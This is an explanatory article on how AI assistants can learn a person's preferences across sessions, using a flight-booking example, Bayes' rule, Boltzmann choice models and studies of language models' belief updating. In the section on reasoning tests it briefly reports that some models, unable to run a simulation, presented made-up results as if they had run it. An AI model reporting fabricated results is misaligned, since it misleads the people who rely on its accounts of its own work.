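# Learning a person's preferences and biases over repeated sessions

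## What is learned about a person, and when

An AI assistant that works with the same person more than once can learn what that person wants from their choices, corrections and remarks. If it keeps track of this evidence, it can revise its estimate during a session (one continuous stretch of interaction) and carry the result into the next. The data are scarce, since a few sessions of minutes to hours yield only tens to hundreds of observations. They are also indirect, because people misread things, hurry, and have predictable biases towards some options. An assistant that takes every choice at face value will therefore learn the errors along with the preferences. Researchers have studied this problem under several names, including user modelling, inverse reinforcement learning and personalisation.

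Suppose an assistant books flights for one traveller over several sessions. In each round it lists a few flights and she picks one, sometimes adding a remark. She never states what an hour of her time is worth and probably could not put a number on it. In the first session she pays $310 for a three-and-a-half-hour flight when a six-hour flight costs $240. She spends $70 to save two and a half hours, so if the choice reflects her preferences, an hour is worth at least $28 to her. Later that evening she declines to pay $90 extra to save an hour and a half, which puts the value at no more than $60 an hour. A week later she takes a five-hour flight at $200 over a four-hour flight at $215, although someone who values an hour at $28 or more should have paid the extra $15.

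She may have misread the duration. The site may have shown the $200 fare as marked down from $320, and she tends to fall for discounts. She may have had no appointment that day. Or the assistant may be wrong to assume that she weighs only price and duration, and she took the $200 flight because it left at ten in the morning and the other left at six. The booking fits all of these explanations, but each calls for a different revision of the estimate.

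Assistants of this kind are already on the market. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports on an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. By November, United Airlines had banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (Stoltz, 2026). Researchers had settled on flight booking as an example earlier. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) paired online workers for a game in which one player described the flight they wanted and the other tried to work out that player's tastes over six rounds. The assistant in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) learns without conversation. It recommends one of three flights, is told which one the user chose, and tries again, for five rounds.

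### Goals, preferences and assumptions

The explanations for the $200 booking involve things that change at very different speeds. The traveller's immediate goal, such as reaching Chicago by noon, may last for minutes, and one remark can replace it. Her willingness to trade money for time, and any weakness for discounts, outlast a single booking, and an assistant can learn them over minutes to hours of interaction. The assistant's assumptions about how people choose change slowest, and the system or its developers should revise them rarely. These assumptions include which features of a flight matter, whether she adds up advantages and drawbacks or rules out every flight with two stops before looking at the price, and whether a discount label affects her.

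Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, give a general account of such layers. They divide an agent's model of the world into states (what is the case now), parameters (the numbers that govern how things influence one another) and structure (which things exist in the model and what influences what). They call inferring states "perception", inferring parameters "learning" and inferring structure "structure learning", and they argue that each should run more slowly than the one before because it needs more data to be accurate. In practice, they write, modellers commonly update states after every observation, parameters after a small batch of observations and structure after a larger batch. Their paper is a conceptual roadmap rather than an experiment, and it is about agents learning about the world in general, but the layers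 also fit the traveller. Her current goal is a state, the value she puts on an hour is a parameter, and the list of things that can sway her choice is structure.

The slower layers need more data than a goal does, because a goal shows up directly in what she says or picks now. The value she puts on an hour affects each choice along with everything else about the flights, and each choice sets only an upper or a lower limit on it. Two bookings left a range from $28 to $60. An assumption about how she chooses makes no predictions without weights, so to compare two assumptions, the assistant has to estimate the weights under each and see which predicts better over many bookings. After three bookings, "she is drawn to discounts" and "she dislikes early departures" predict her choices equally well. The number of candidates is also enormous, because the number of possible causal networks grows faster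 than exponentially with the number of hidden variables, as Da Costa and colleagues point out. They add that several structures may fit equally well even with unlimited data, so they recommend keeping a probability for each of several structures rather than committing to one.

When a goal lasts only a few minutes, the assistant has to infer it from a few minutes of evidence. It can do this only because what it has already learned about the person's slower-changing traits narrows the possibilities. If the assistant knows that a person nearly always pays to save time, a sudden run of slow, cheap bookings suggests a different kind of trip. Without that knowledge, the same bookings would look like the person's ordinary taste. The assistant can also make the opposite mistake. If it revised its assumptions after every odd booking, it could always explain the last choice but would predict the next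 one badly.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) uses slightly different categories: the immediate context, temporary goals that emerge over a session, and stable characteristics that take long-term learning to capture. It identifies separating stable signal from passing noise as the key challenge. The scheme has no layer for the system's own assumptions, and without one, a wrong assumption can be mistaken for a stable trait. For example, if the assistant doesn't take departure times into account, it will mistake a traveller who hates early mornings for one who is careless with her time.

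### The basic terms

A *preference* is what the person would rather have, all things considered. *Preference parameters* are numbers that say how much she values each feature of an outcome, and a *reward function*, or *utility*, is the rule that turns those numbers into a score for each option. The flight studies use a weighted sum,

U(flight) = θ₁ × feature₁ + θ₂ × feature₂ + …,

where each θ is a weight. If the traveller values an hour at $40, the utility of a flight in dollars is minus its price, minus 40 times its duration in hours. The $310 flight then scores −450 and the $240 flight −480, so she prefers the faster one. Qiu and colleagues describe a flight by departure time, duration, number of stops and cost, and allow five possible weights on each, from a strong preference for low values to a strong preference for high ones. That makes 625 combinations, or 624 possible users once one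 leaves out the user who cares about nothing.

A *choice model* is the assistant's assumption about how preferences produce the choices it observes. The simplest model assumes the person always picks the option with the highest utility. Boltzmann choice instead makes better options more likely to be picked, but not certain. The Bayesian Assistant of Qiu and colleagues keeps a probability for each of the 624 users and updates it by checking whether that user's weights are compatible with the observed choice. Under a strict rule of this kind, one accidental choice can permanently eliminate the true weights.

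*Feedback* is anything the person does that gives evidence about her preferences. It includes choices, corrections ("not that one, I need to leave from the other airport") and ratings after the trip, though a low rating may reflect a delay and have nothing to do with the flight she wanted. Language is often the richest kind. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks for "the JetBlue flight", which also happens to be expensive. The choice alone would suggest that the user likes expensive JetBlue flights, but the wording indicates that the airline mattered and doesn't show how the user feels about price.

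Lin and colleagues measured what words add by building three versions of an assistant and testing how often the weights each one inferred picked the right flight from three new ones. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The version that used only the flight each remark referred to reached 52.8%, and the one that used only what the remark said about tastes reached 57.8%. Combining the two reached 59.1%, about as good as knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the rest. Language helped most at the start. People kept mentioning the same few salient features, while each new choice gave evidence about all the features, so the choices mattered more as the rounds went on. The players were acting out tastes the experimenters had assigned them, so the study had a known right answer, but it leaves open how people talk about their own preferences.

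*Noise* is random error in feedback, such as misreading a duration or tapping the wrong line, and it averages out over many answers. *Bias* is a systematic gap between what a person chooses and what she prefers, and more data of the same kind do not remove it. Suppose the traveller values an hour at $40 and a discount label sways her as much as a $30 price cut. With that label, the five-hour, $200 flight beats the $215 flight by $5, and she picks it. If cheap, slow flights carry such labels more often than fast ones do, an assistant that ignores labels will underestimate the value of her time. Another hundred bookings will reduce its uncertainty without correcting the error.

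People do not always choose what they say they want. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their flight preferences and then choose one flight from each of five sets of three. Every assistant they tested predicted these choices much less accurately than those of simulated users, for whom accuracy approached 80% after five rounds. The researchers attributed the lower accuracy to choices that did not match the stated preferences. The mismatch could come from noise or bias in the choices, or from the statements themselves, since people can misjudge how much they care about the number of stops.

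### From Lumière to language models

The idea of tracking a person's passing goals separately from their lasting traits goes back at least to the Lumière project, which Microsoft Research began in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; text dates from 1998) describes a prototype for the Excel spreadsheet that watched a user's mouse and keyboard and maintained probabilities for about 40 problems the user might be having. Because the user's goal could change from one moment to the next, the prototype gave an observed action less weight as further actions followed. For some kinds of evidence, experts specified a half-life counted in user actions. A separate variable, the profile, represented expertise and changed slowly or not at all. The prototype stored on the computer which key tasks the user had completed and which help topics they had read, and used that record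 in later sessions. Lumière learned about users' competence and needs more than their preferences.

Before building the system, the team had human experts watch users on a screen from another room and type advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. The experts could often recognise what a user was trying to do, though seldom with certainty. When they guessed wrong, users took the advice seriously and began trying out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as confirmation and gave more of the same advice. A system that learns from behaviour it has influenced can make the same mistake.

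The Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97 grew out of Lumière but kept only the fast layer, which considered just the most recent events. It had no persistent profile and did not reason about the user's competence.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's preferences, represented as a reward function, from their behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for good behaviour. *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (Russell, 1998) posed the problem, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the first methods for extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function is useful to an assistant because it transfers to new choices. When none of the flights a person has booked before is on offer, a record of those bookings is of no direct use, but the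 weights behind them still apply to the new list.

Researchers have since worked on two problems with that early work. The first is that it assumed optimal behaviour, so it could not account for noise or bias. The second is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal and so fits any data. For example, a traveller who does not care which flight she takes might have made exactly the bookings on record. Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the reward functions that fit. The designer has to choose these criteria because they cannot be inferred from the behaviour.

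Language models can use a person's remarks, which earlier systems could barely do, and they have broad knowledge of what people tend to want. They can rely on that knowledge instead of learning about the individual. Qiu and colleagues found that most of the models they tested, which included Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, improved little after the first round with a simulated user, while the Bayesian Assistant kept improving. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* attributes this to simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. With human users, the untrained models did well from the first round because many people do want cheap flights, but then did not improve. Such an assistant would serve the average traveller but would not learn that a particular traveller pays more to save time.

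Training can change this. When Qiu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the Bayesian Assistant, including its wrong early guesses, the models learned over successive rounds and did better than models trained on the correct answers. With human users they also did better than the Bayesian Assistant, which the researchers attribute to the models' greater tolerance of inconsistent choices. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the inside of one of these models. Its recommendations agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's 84% of the time, against 69% for its counterpart trained on correct answers. Its middle layers held a readable estimate of the user's weights, which partly determined its recommendations. All these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their failures before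 training are weak evidence about current assistants. The tests also end after five rounds with one user. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) extends the setting to agents that remember a user's preferences across sessions, the kind of slow profile that Office '97 left out, and reports better collaboration, based partly on a study with human users.

The assistant still needs a rule for how far one surprising choice, such as the $200 booking, should change an estimate based on earlier ones. Bayes' rule provides this once the assistant has a model of how the person chooses. The assistant also has to decide whether to book, ask or wait before the estimate is firm. Work on assistance games models this problem as a human and a machine sharing a goal that only the human knows. Even an unlimited number of bookings might not show whether a choice reflects a preference or a bias. A traveller who gets $30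 worth of pleasure from a bargain will always choose the same flight as one who overvalues discounted flights by $30 because discount labels mislead them, but only the first would benefit from the assistant finding more discounts.

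## Revising the estimate after each choice

Bayes' rule turns the belief held before a choice (the prior) into a belief that takes the choice into account (the posterior). For preference parameters it reads

P(θ | c, O) = P(c | θ, O) × P(θ) / P(c | O).

Here θ is one candidate set of preference parameters, O is the list of options offered, and c is the option the person chose. P(θ) is the candidate's prior probability, and P(θ | c, O) is its posterior probability. The likelihood, P(c | θ, O), is the probability that a person with preferences θ would choose c from O. The denominator, P(c | O), is the average likelihood across all candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. A candidate gains probability if its likelihood is above this average and loses probability if it is below.

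The likelihood has to come from a choice model. The usual one in inverse reinforcement learning, which Lin and colleagues also adopt, is Boltzmann choice:

P(c | θ, O) = exp(β × U(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × U(o; θ)).

U(o; θ) is the utility of option o to a person with preferences θ, the sum Σ runs over every option o in the list, and exp is the exponential function. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. One option is exp(β × the difference in their utilities) times as likely as another, so only differences in utility affect the probabilities. Under this model, mistakes are therefore common between flights that are almost equally good and rare between flights whose utilities differ greatly. Because β multiplies utility, doubling every utility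 has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β can be interpreted only once the units of utility are fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose the assistant considers only two hypotheses, that the traveller cares about price or that she cares about duration, and initially gives each a probability of one half. In every round, she chooses between a cheap, slow flight and a fast, expensive one. If she cares about price, the cheap flight gives her 1 more unit of utility than the fast one. If she cares about duration, the fast flight gives her 1 more unit than the cheap one. The assistant assumes β = 2.

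She picks the cheap flight. A traveller who cares about price would do this with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881, and one who cares about duration with probability 1 / (e² + 1) = 0.119. Bayes' rule gives the price hypothesis a posterior probability of

(0.881 × 0.5) / (0.881 × 0.5 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 0.881.

This posterior is the prior for the next round. If she picks the cheap flight again, the price hypothesis rises to

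(0.881 × 0.881) / (0.881 × 0.881 + 0.119 × 0.119) = 0.982.

If she picks the fast flight in the second round instead, the two likelihoods swap and the probability of the price hypothesis falls back to 0.5, its value before either choice.

The arithmetic is easier in odds, and the price hypothesis starts at 1 to 1. Each cheap choice multiplies the odds by e², about 7.4, and each fast choice divides them by the same number. Two cheap choices give odds of about 55 to 1, or a probability of 0.982.

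If the assistant instead assumes β = 0.5 and everything else stays the same, the first cheap choice multiplies the odds by only e^0.5, about 1.65, and the probability of the price hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.622. The traveller would have to make four cheap choices in a row to bring it to 0.881, which a single choice did before. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how reliable the assistant assumes she is. An assistant that sets β too high will overreact to an accidental choice, while one that sets it too low will need many sessions to learn an obvious preference. This example assumes a value for β, but an assistant can also estimate it from data.

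How much a choice changes the belief depends as much on the options as on β. If one flight is both cheaper and faster, both hypotheses predict that she will take it, so the belief doesn't change when she does. If the flights are so similar that the better one under each hypothesis has an advantage of only 0.1, her choice of the cheaper flight at β = 2 raises the probability of the price hypothesis from 0.5 to just 0.55.

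### The surprising booking

The same calculation shows how to treat the traveller's $200 flight, which did not fit her earlier bookings. In this example, an hour of her time is worth either $40 or $10 to her, with equal prior probability. Utility is in dollars and β is 0.05 per dollar, so a flight with a $20 advantage is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as its rival.

| Her choice | Probability if an hour is worth $40 | Probability if an hour is worth $10 | Belief in $40 afterwards |
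|---|---|---|---|
| $310 for 3.5 hours over $240 for 6 hours | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Declines to pay $90 extra to save 1.5 hours | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| $200 for 5 hours over $215 for 4 hours | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.74 |

The third booking is only moderate evidence against $40 an hour. A person who values an hour at $40 would make that choice about one time in five, because at that rate the flight she gave up was only $25 better. A person who values an hour at $10 would have been much less likely to make the first booking, so the first booking is still the stronger evidence.

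Qiu and colleagues gave their Bayesian Assistant a strict rule, equivalent to an infinite β, that fails on the same three bookings. The first booking rules out $10 and the third rules out $40, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. The strict rule works for their simulated users, who never make mistakes. Lin and colleagues also set β to infinity in their experiments, because their players nearly always described the best flight. A finite β is safer with real customers, who can make mistakes.

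### Why order does not matter, and why one best guess is not enough

When a learner receives evidence step by step, applying Bayes' rule repeatedly makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood of each observation (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026, *From Prompts to Posteriors*). Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a cheap choice followed by a fast one leaves the same belief as the reverse. An assistant can therefore update after every booking or work through the whole record at the end of the evening and get the same result.

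The simple product is valid only if her preferences stay the same throughout and each choice depends only on those preferences and the flights on offer at the time. If she gets a better-paid job in March, her April bookings are better evidence of her current preferences than her January ones, but the product gives them equal weight. The second condition fails if an expensive flight in one round makes the next round's prices look low to her.

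The assistant should store the probability of each hypothesis, not just the most probable hypothesis. The best guess after either one or two cheap choices is that she cares about price, but its probability is 0.881 after one and 0.982 after two. If she then makes a fast choice, the probability should fall to 0.5 in the first case and 0.881 in the second. An assistant that has stored only "cares about price" cannot tell which case it is in. It will also be overconfident. After one cheap choice, it expects another with probability 0.881, while the full belief gives 0.79 because she may care about duration and have chosen the cheap option by mistake.

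The Bayesian Assistant recommends flights using only the average weights from its belief. This is enough for ranking because, when utility is a weighted sum, a flight's expected utility under the full belief equals its utility under the average weights. The assistant still needs the whole distribution to update its belief after the next choice.

Keeping the whole distribution takes little computation when there are few candidates. With 624 possible users, the assistant stores 624 probabilities, multiplies each by a likelihood and divides by the total. With eight features at five levels each, there would be 390,624 candidates. If the weights can take any value, the total becomes an integral that often has no exact solution and is usually approximated with random samples.

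The assistant also needs a prior before the user's first choice. Qiu and colleagues gave every possible user the same probability. A company with many customers can instead base the prior on its other customers' choices. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) describes a method for assistants without such records. A language model reads a description of the choice task, and of the user if one is available, and estimates quantities such as how much the user would pay for an improvement. The method converts these estimates into starting weights for a Boltzmann choice model, which economists call multinomial logit, and then revises the weights using observed choices. On most datasets, a prior based on the task description alone was almost as useful as one that also used information about the user.

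The assistant needs a few more rounds if its prior is bad and a few fewer if it is reasonable. If the assistant in the worked example had started at 0.8 for price, one fast choice at β = 2 would have brought that down to 0.35. At β = 0.5, three fast choices would have been needed to bring it below 0.5.

### How closely language models follow the rule

Most assistants now run on language models, which do not do this calculation unless someone builds it in or they develop it on their own. Qiu and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2026) measured how far the models fall short of it. After each of the five rounds with a simulated user, they tested the assistant without feedback on 100 new sets of three flights, where guessing would score 33%.

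| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

After five choices, even the exact calculation got about one flight in five wrong, because many sets of weights were still consistent with those choices. The best untrained model needed five rounds to become as accurate as the exact calculation was after one. Asking the models to reason step by step, describing the flights in plain numbers, and extending the interaction to 30 rounds brought no meaningful improvement.

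The 720 human participants played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. They learned from round to round more clearly than most of the models did, but they also ended far below the exact calculation. People are an undemanding standard here because it is hard to keep track of four weights at once in one's head from a handful of choices.

Some of the models had learned more about the user's preferences than their recommendations showed, so part of the problem was in turning an estimate into a choice. When the researchers asked the models questions such as how much the user cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5, and then calculated the best flight from the answers, final accuracy rose from 37% to 48% for Gemma 2 9B and from 51% to 57% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

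Training narrowed the gap considerably. The researchers generated ten five-round conversations for each simulated user and trained three small models to imitate the assistant's side. They had expected the Bayesian Assistant's guesses to work better than the correct answers because they thought the guesses would teach the model to stay uncertain and revise. The correct answers cannot teach this in the early rounds because they depend on facts about the user that the conversation has not yet revealed. The model trained on guesses also responded more strongly to informative choices, such as a choice between flights that differ in a single feature.

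What the models learned from flights carried over to other tasks. Without further training, Gemma's final accuracy on a similar task with hotels was 66%, against 37% for the original model. On a shopping task with real product descriptions, it was 73%, against 54%. The shopping result matters more in practice, because what shoppers might want is too varied and too vague for anyone to write down an exact Bayesian assistant. Models trained directly on shopping data still did better. The gains were less clear with human users, but the trained model did much better than the original with those whose choices fully matched their stated preferences.

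### Whether the trained models use what they have inferred

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant without holding anything like a belief about the user, so Tsvilodub and colleagues looked for such a belief in the Gemma models. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses agreed with it 84% of the time, and the one trained on correct answers agreed 69% of the time. Bayes' rule requires that the order of the earlier rounds not matter, and reordering them did not significantly change either rate. Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one also made no significant difference, but replacing three lowered both rates.

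When the first model disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%. When the model trained on correct answers disagreed, it gave them 48% and 26%, so its mistakes were closer to random.

To test whether the model bases its recommendations on its internal estimate, the researchers averaged its internal activity over conversations with the strongest evidence for a particular taste, such as a taste for low prices. They then blended that average into the middle layers during other conversations. If the model relies on its estimate, its recommendation should change exactly when the Bayesian Assistant's would. The model trained on guesses behaved this way with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, while the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Blending in a random pattern of the same strength had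 almost no effect on the recommendations.

A further test separated errors in each model's estimate from errors in how the model used it. The researchers read out the estimate and passed it to the exact calculation. For the model trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the model was already using its estimate about as well as possible, and its remaining errors came mostly from the estimate itself. For the other model, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so its estimate contained information about the user that the model was not using.

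This is fairly good evidence that the training gives the model an estimate that it uses, at least in part, but the model does not seem to compute it as the worked example does. When the researchers blocked every route except one that passes a running estimate from round to round, agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they allowed only a route that gathers evidence from all the rounds at once, it fell less, to 0.68. The model apparently goes back over the conversation each time. The two methods are equivalent for the exact rule, but a model that works this way needs the earlier choices to remain in the conversation.

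### Longer conversations and newer models

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on sequences of evidence longer than five rounds. In the simplest task, the models were shown 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one. The small models' estimates stayed too close to one half. The large models often overshot, giving near-certain predictions of heads or tails when the flips supported a much more moderate probability.

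Their second task is closer to learning a person's preferences. A model was given 50 film ratings from one user, with the titles and genres hidden, and had to work out which of four types of viewer the user was and how that user would rate another film. Larger models were better at identifying the type. Their distance from the exact posterior, on a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 100 means none, fell from 61 for the smallest Llama model to 45 for the largest. But the distance for the predicted rating rose from 28 to 53. Some gap was to be expected, because the exact calculation used the full spread of each type's ratings while the models had only averages, but this does not explain why the gap widened as the models got better at identifying the type. Reminding models of the type they had inferred improved some models' predictions, but not reliably.

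When the models judged the urgency of medical complaints, they again made inferences that they did not fully use. Some simulated patients exaggerated their symptoms and others played them down. Midway through the conversation, the strongest models put a probability of about 0.80 on the right reporting style, but they did not consistently correct for it. Even when patients reported accurately, the models graded most "urgent" cases as emergencies. In a further task, on social conflicts, talking with the user biased the models' judgements in the user's favour.

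Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, measured whether updating gets worse as an interaction goes on. The hidden quantity was an opponent's strategy in a game rather than a customer's taste, but their simplest game has the same structure as the worked example. In one version, the first type of opponent plays action A with probability 0.28 and the second type with probability 0.63. Every A should therefore multiply the odds that the opponent is the second type by 2.25, whether it comes in round 2 or round 12.

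The researchers compared these required changes with the changes in the estimates they read from inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. By round 10, the correlation had fallen to less than half its initial value. In Llama, the early revisions were about the right size and the later ones were too small. The opponent's first and most recent moves were also the easiest to recover from Llama's internal state, and the middle moves were the hardest. An assistant with this pattern would give too much weight to a customer's first and latest bookings, although the order should make no difference.

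Some of the decline may come from the measure. A model that is already 98% confident needs to rise only to 99.1% to multiply the odds by 2.25, and if it rises only to 98.5%, it will appear to have ignored most of the evidence. This error hardly affects the next decision, but it would matter more if later evidence pointed the other way, because the model would be slow to change its estimate.

The researchers repeated the test on three newer commercial models, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used the beliefs the models stated because the models' internal states are not accessible. All three declined, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, declined more slowly.

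Written reasoning made a larger difference in October 2026 tests by Filbry and colleagues. Their main task was to classify a fictional protein into one of eight classes from a series of experiments. The prompt contained the prior and all the information needed to calculate the likelihoods. They ran five open models without reasoning, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, and all five ended up giving the right class a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian learner did. With reasoning, the three models that support it came close to the exact posterior however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the exact learner throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

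In a harder version, where the likelihoods have no exact formula, the models could not match the exact learner by reasoning alone. They identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, and some reported made-up results as if they had. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a tool for running Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the exact learner.

This updates the findings of Qiu and colleagues, whose models had not been trained to reason at length and gained little from step-by-step prompting. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, but the trend suggests that a current assistant with reasoning and a code tool can do the arithmetic for a short session.

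Filbry and colleagues asked three models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film scoring above each of two thresholds. When they asked each question in a new chat, the answers contradicted one another in more than half of cases for almost every model and type of question. Within a single chat, the rate dropped to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The researchers conclude that an assistant should keep an explicit record of its beliefs between conversations, which people can also inspect.

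The protein task is also easier than learning a real customer's preferences in one important respect, because the prompt specifies how likely each result is under each hypothesis. For the traveller, the assistant has to assume those likelihoods, using a value for β and a list of features it thinks she cares about. Any mistake in these assumptions will affect the estimate, even if the arithmetic is correct.

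## Random error and the number of answers needed

When the traveller picks one of two flights, the assistant learns at most one bit, and usually less, because she sometimes picks the worse flight by mistake. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls this an important limitation of learning from comparisons. A few sessions allow only tens to hundreds of answers, so it matters how many a usable estimate needs.

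### What one comparison teaches

Suppose two options differ in a single feature, by d units, and the person gives that feature a weight of w. Under Boltzmann choice, she picks the option with more of it with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βwd)). Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows the estimate of a parameter on average. One such answer gives

I(w) = β² × d² × p(1 − p).

The formula comes from the log-likelihood. As w increases, the log-probability of her answer changes at the rate βd(y − p), where y is 1 if she picked the option with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. The variance of that rate is the Fisher information.

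The factor β² means that the assistant learns more from each answer when the person is reliable. The factor d² means that the choice depends more heavily on w when the options differ more. The factor p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the outcome is, peaking at one quarter when either choice is equally likely and falling towards zero as one choice becomes certain. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) interprets the version for many features in the same way. But a larger d also pushes p towards 1, so beyond some point increasing d makes the answer less informative.

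Information from independent answers adds up, and the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With β = 1 and w = 1, a standard error of 0.2 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 for the weight and requires total information of 1 / 0.2² = 25.

| Feature difference d | Chance of picking the better option | Information per answer | Answers needed | Time at 20 seconds each |
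|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.059 | 426 | 142 minutes |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 127 | 42 minutes |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.439 | 57 | 19 minutes |
| 4 | 98% | 0.283 | 88 | 29 minutes |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.089 | 282 | 94 minutes |

The best spacing is about 2.4, where she picks the better option roughly 11 times in 12. Even at that spacing, estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.2 takes 19 minutes of uninterrupted questions. Halving the standard error to 0.1 takes four times as long.

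The assistant can't simply choose this spacing, because it depends on the weight the assistant is trying to learn. Statisticians call such a design locally optimal, as *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) explains. If w is really 2, a spacing of 2.4 requires 536 answers for the same standard error, while a spacing of 1.2 requires 228.

A second feature with a known weight makes the first feature's weight easier to estimate, because the second can offset the first. Suppose utility is in dollars, β is 0.05 per dollar and an hour is worth $40 to the traveller. A flight that saves two hours for an extra $80 leaves her indifferent, so p is one half even though the time difference is large. Sixteen such answers bring the standard error for the value of an hour to $5. If the assistant guesses $60 an hour and offers the two hours for $120,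 it needs 38 answers for the same standard error.

These figures rely on a large-sample formula, which can mislead when answers are few. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, study when a maximum likelihood estimate exists, meaning a set of weights that makes the observed answers most probable. At the best spacing, there is a 42% chance that ten answers all favour the better option. The estimate of w is then infinite, since a larger weight always fits unanimous answers better. A prior or another correction keeps the estimate finite, but Li and Xu point out that its size then depends mainly on the correction chosen.

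### More features, more answers

With several features, d becomes a list of differences and the information becomes a matrix, β² × p(1 − p) × ddᵀ. A single comparison gives information about only one combination of the weights, which is set by how the two flights differ. If each hour saved always costs $30, then however many bookings she makes, they will show only whether she values an hour at more or less than $30 and how strongly the difference affects her choices.

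How fast the number of answers needed grows depends on how the assistant builds the questions. The table below again uses β = 1 and a target standard error of 0.2 on each weight, with every feature's true weight set to 1. In the last column, the two options differ by one unit in every feature, in a random direction for each.

| Features | One feature per question, d = 1 | One feature per question, d = 2.4 | All features in every question, d = 1 |
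|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 57 | 127 |
| 4 | 509 | 228 | 208 |
| 8 | 1,017 | 455 | 267 |

If each question varies only one feature, the number of answers needed is proportional to the number of features. Varying all the features together takes far fewer answers in theory, because each answer provides some information about every weight. But the person then has to weigh eight differences at once, and she will probably make more mistakes. If that halves β, the number of answers needed rises from 267 to 579, which is more than one-feature questions need at the best spacing.

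Ranking a few flights usually takes far less precision than this. The Bayesian Assistant reached 81% accuracy after five choices, although its simulated users made no errors, so each choice gave it more information than a real customer's would.

### Reliability and strength of preference

The probability p depends on β and w only through their product. A traveller who chooses carelessly but has strong preferences (β = 0.5, w = 2) is therefore as likely to pick the better option, at every spacing, as one who chooses carefully but has weak preferences (β = 2, w = 0.5). At d = 1, both pick it 73% of the time. Li and Xu state the general result that multiplying all the weights and the noise scale by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged, so they fix the noise scale instead of estimating it.

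This doesn't affect the ranking of options, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number keeps their order. Ratios of weights don't change either. For example, the value of an hour is the weight on time divided by the weight on price, so β cancels.

The confusion matters when an assistant compares people. If two travellers want the last seat on a direct flight, the one with the larger βw may want it more, or she may only click more carefully. *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* handles the same problem for four groups of trainees. It compares the pay that each group would give up for an improvement instead of the groups' raw weights, which it treats as incomparable because their scales differ.

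It also matters when the assistant weighs a preference against a drawback that never appeared in the choices. Suppose the assistant must decide whether a better flight is worth interrupting her dinner. If βw is 1, then w could be 0.5 or 2, so the gain from the better flight is uncertain by a factor of four. A cost in dollars avoids this problem if price was one of the features. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes the related problem that utilities can't be compared across domains when people compare items only within each domain. If a traveller compares flights only with flights and hotels only with hotels, the assistant may be unable to tell which she cares about more.

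Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain that a person's choices look random to a researcher whenever factors outside the model drive them. Choices that look random are therefore not always careless. A traveller who hates early departures will seem unreliable to an assistant that tracks only price and duration, however carefully she chooses.

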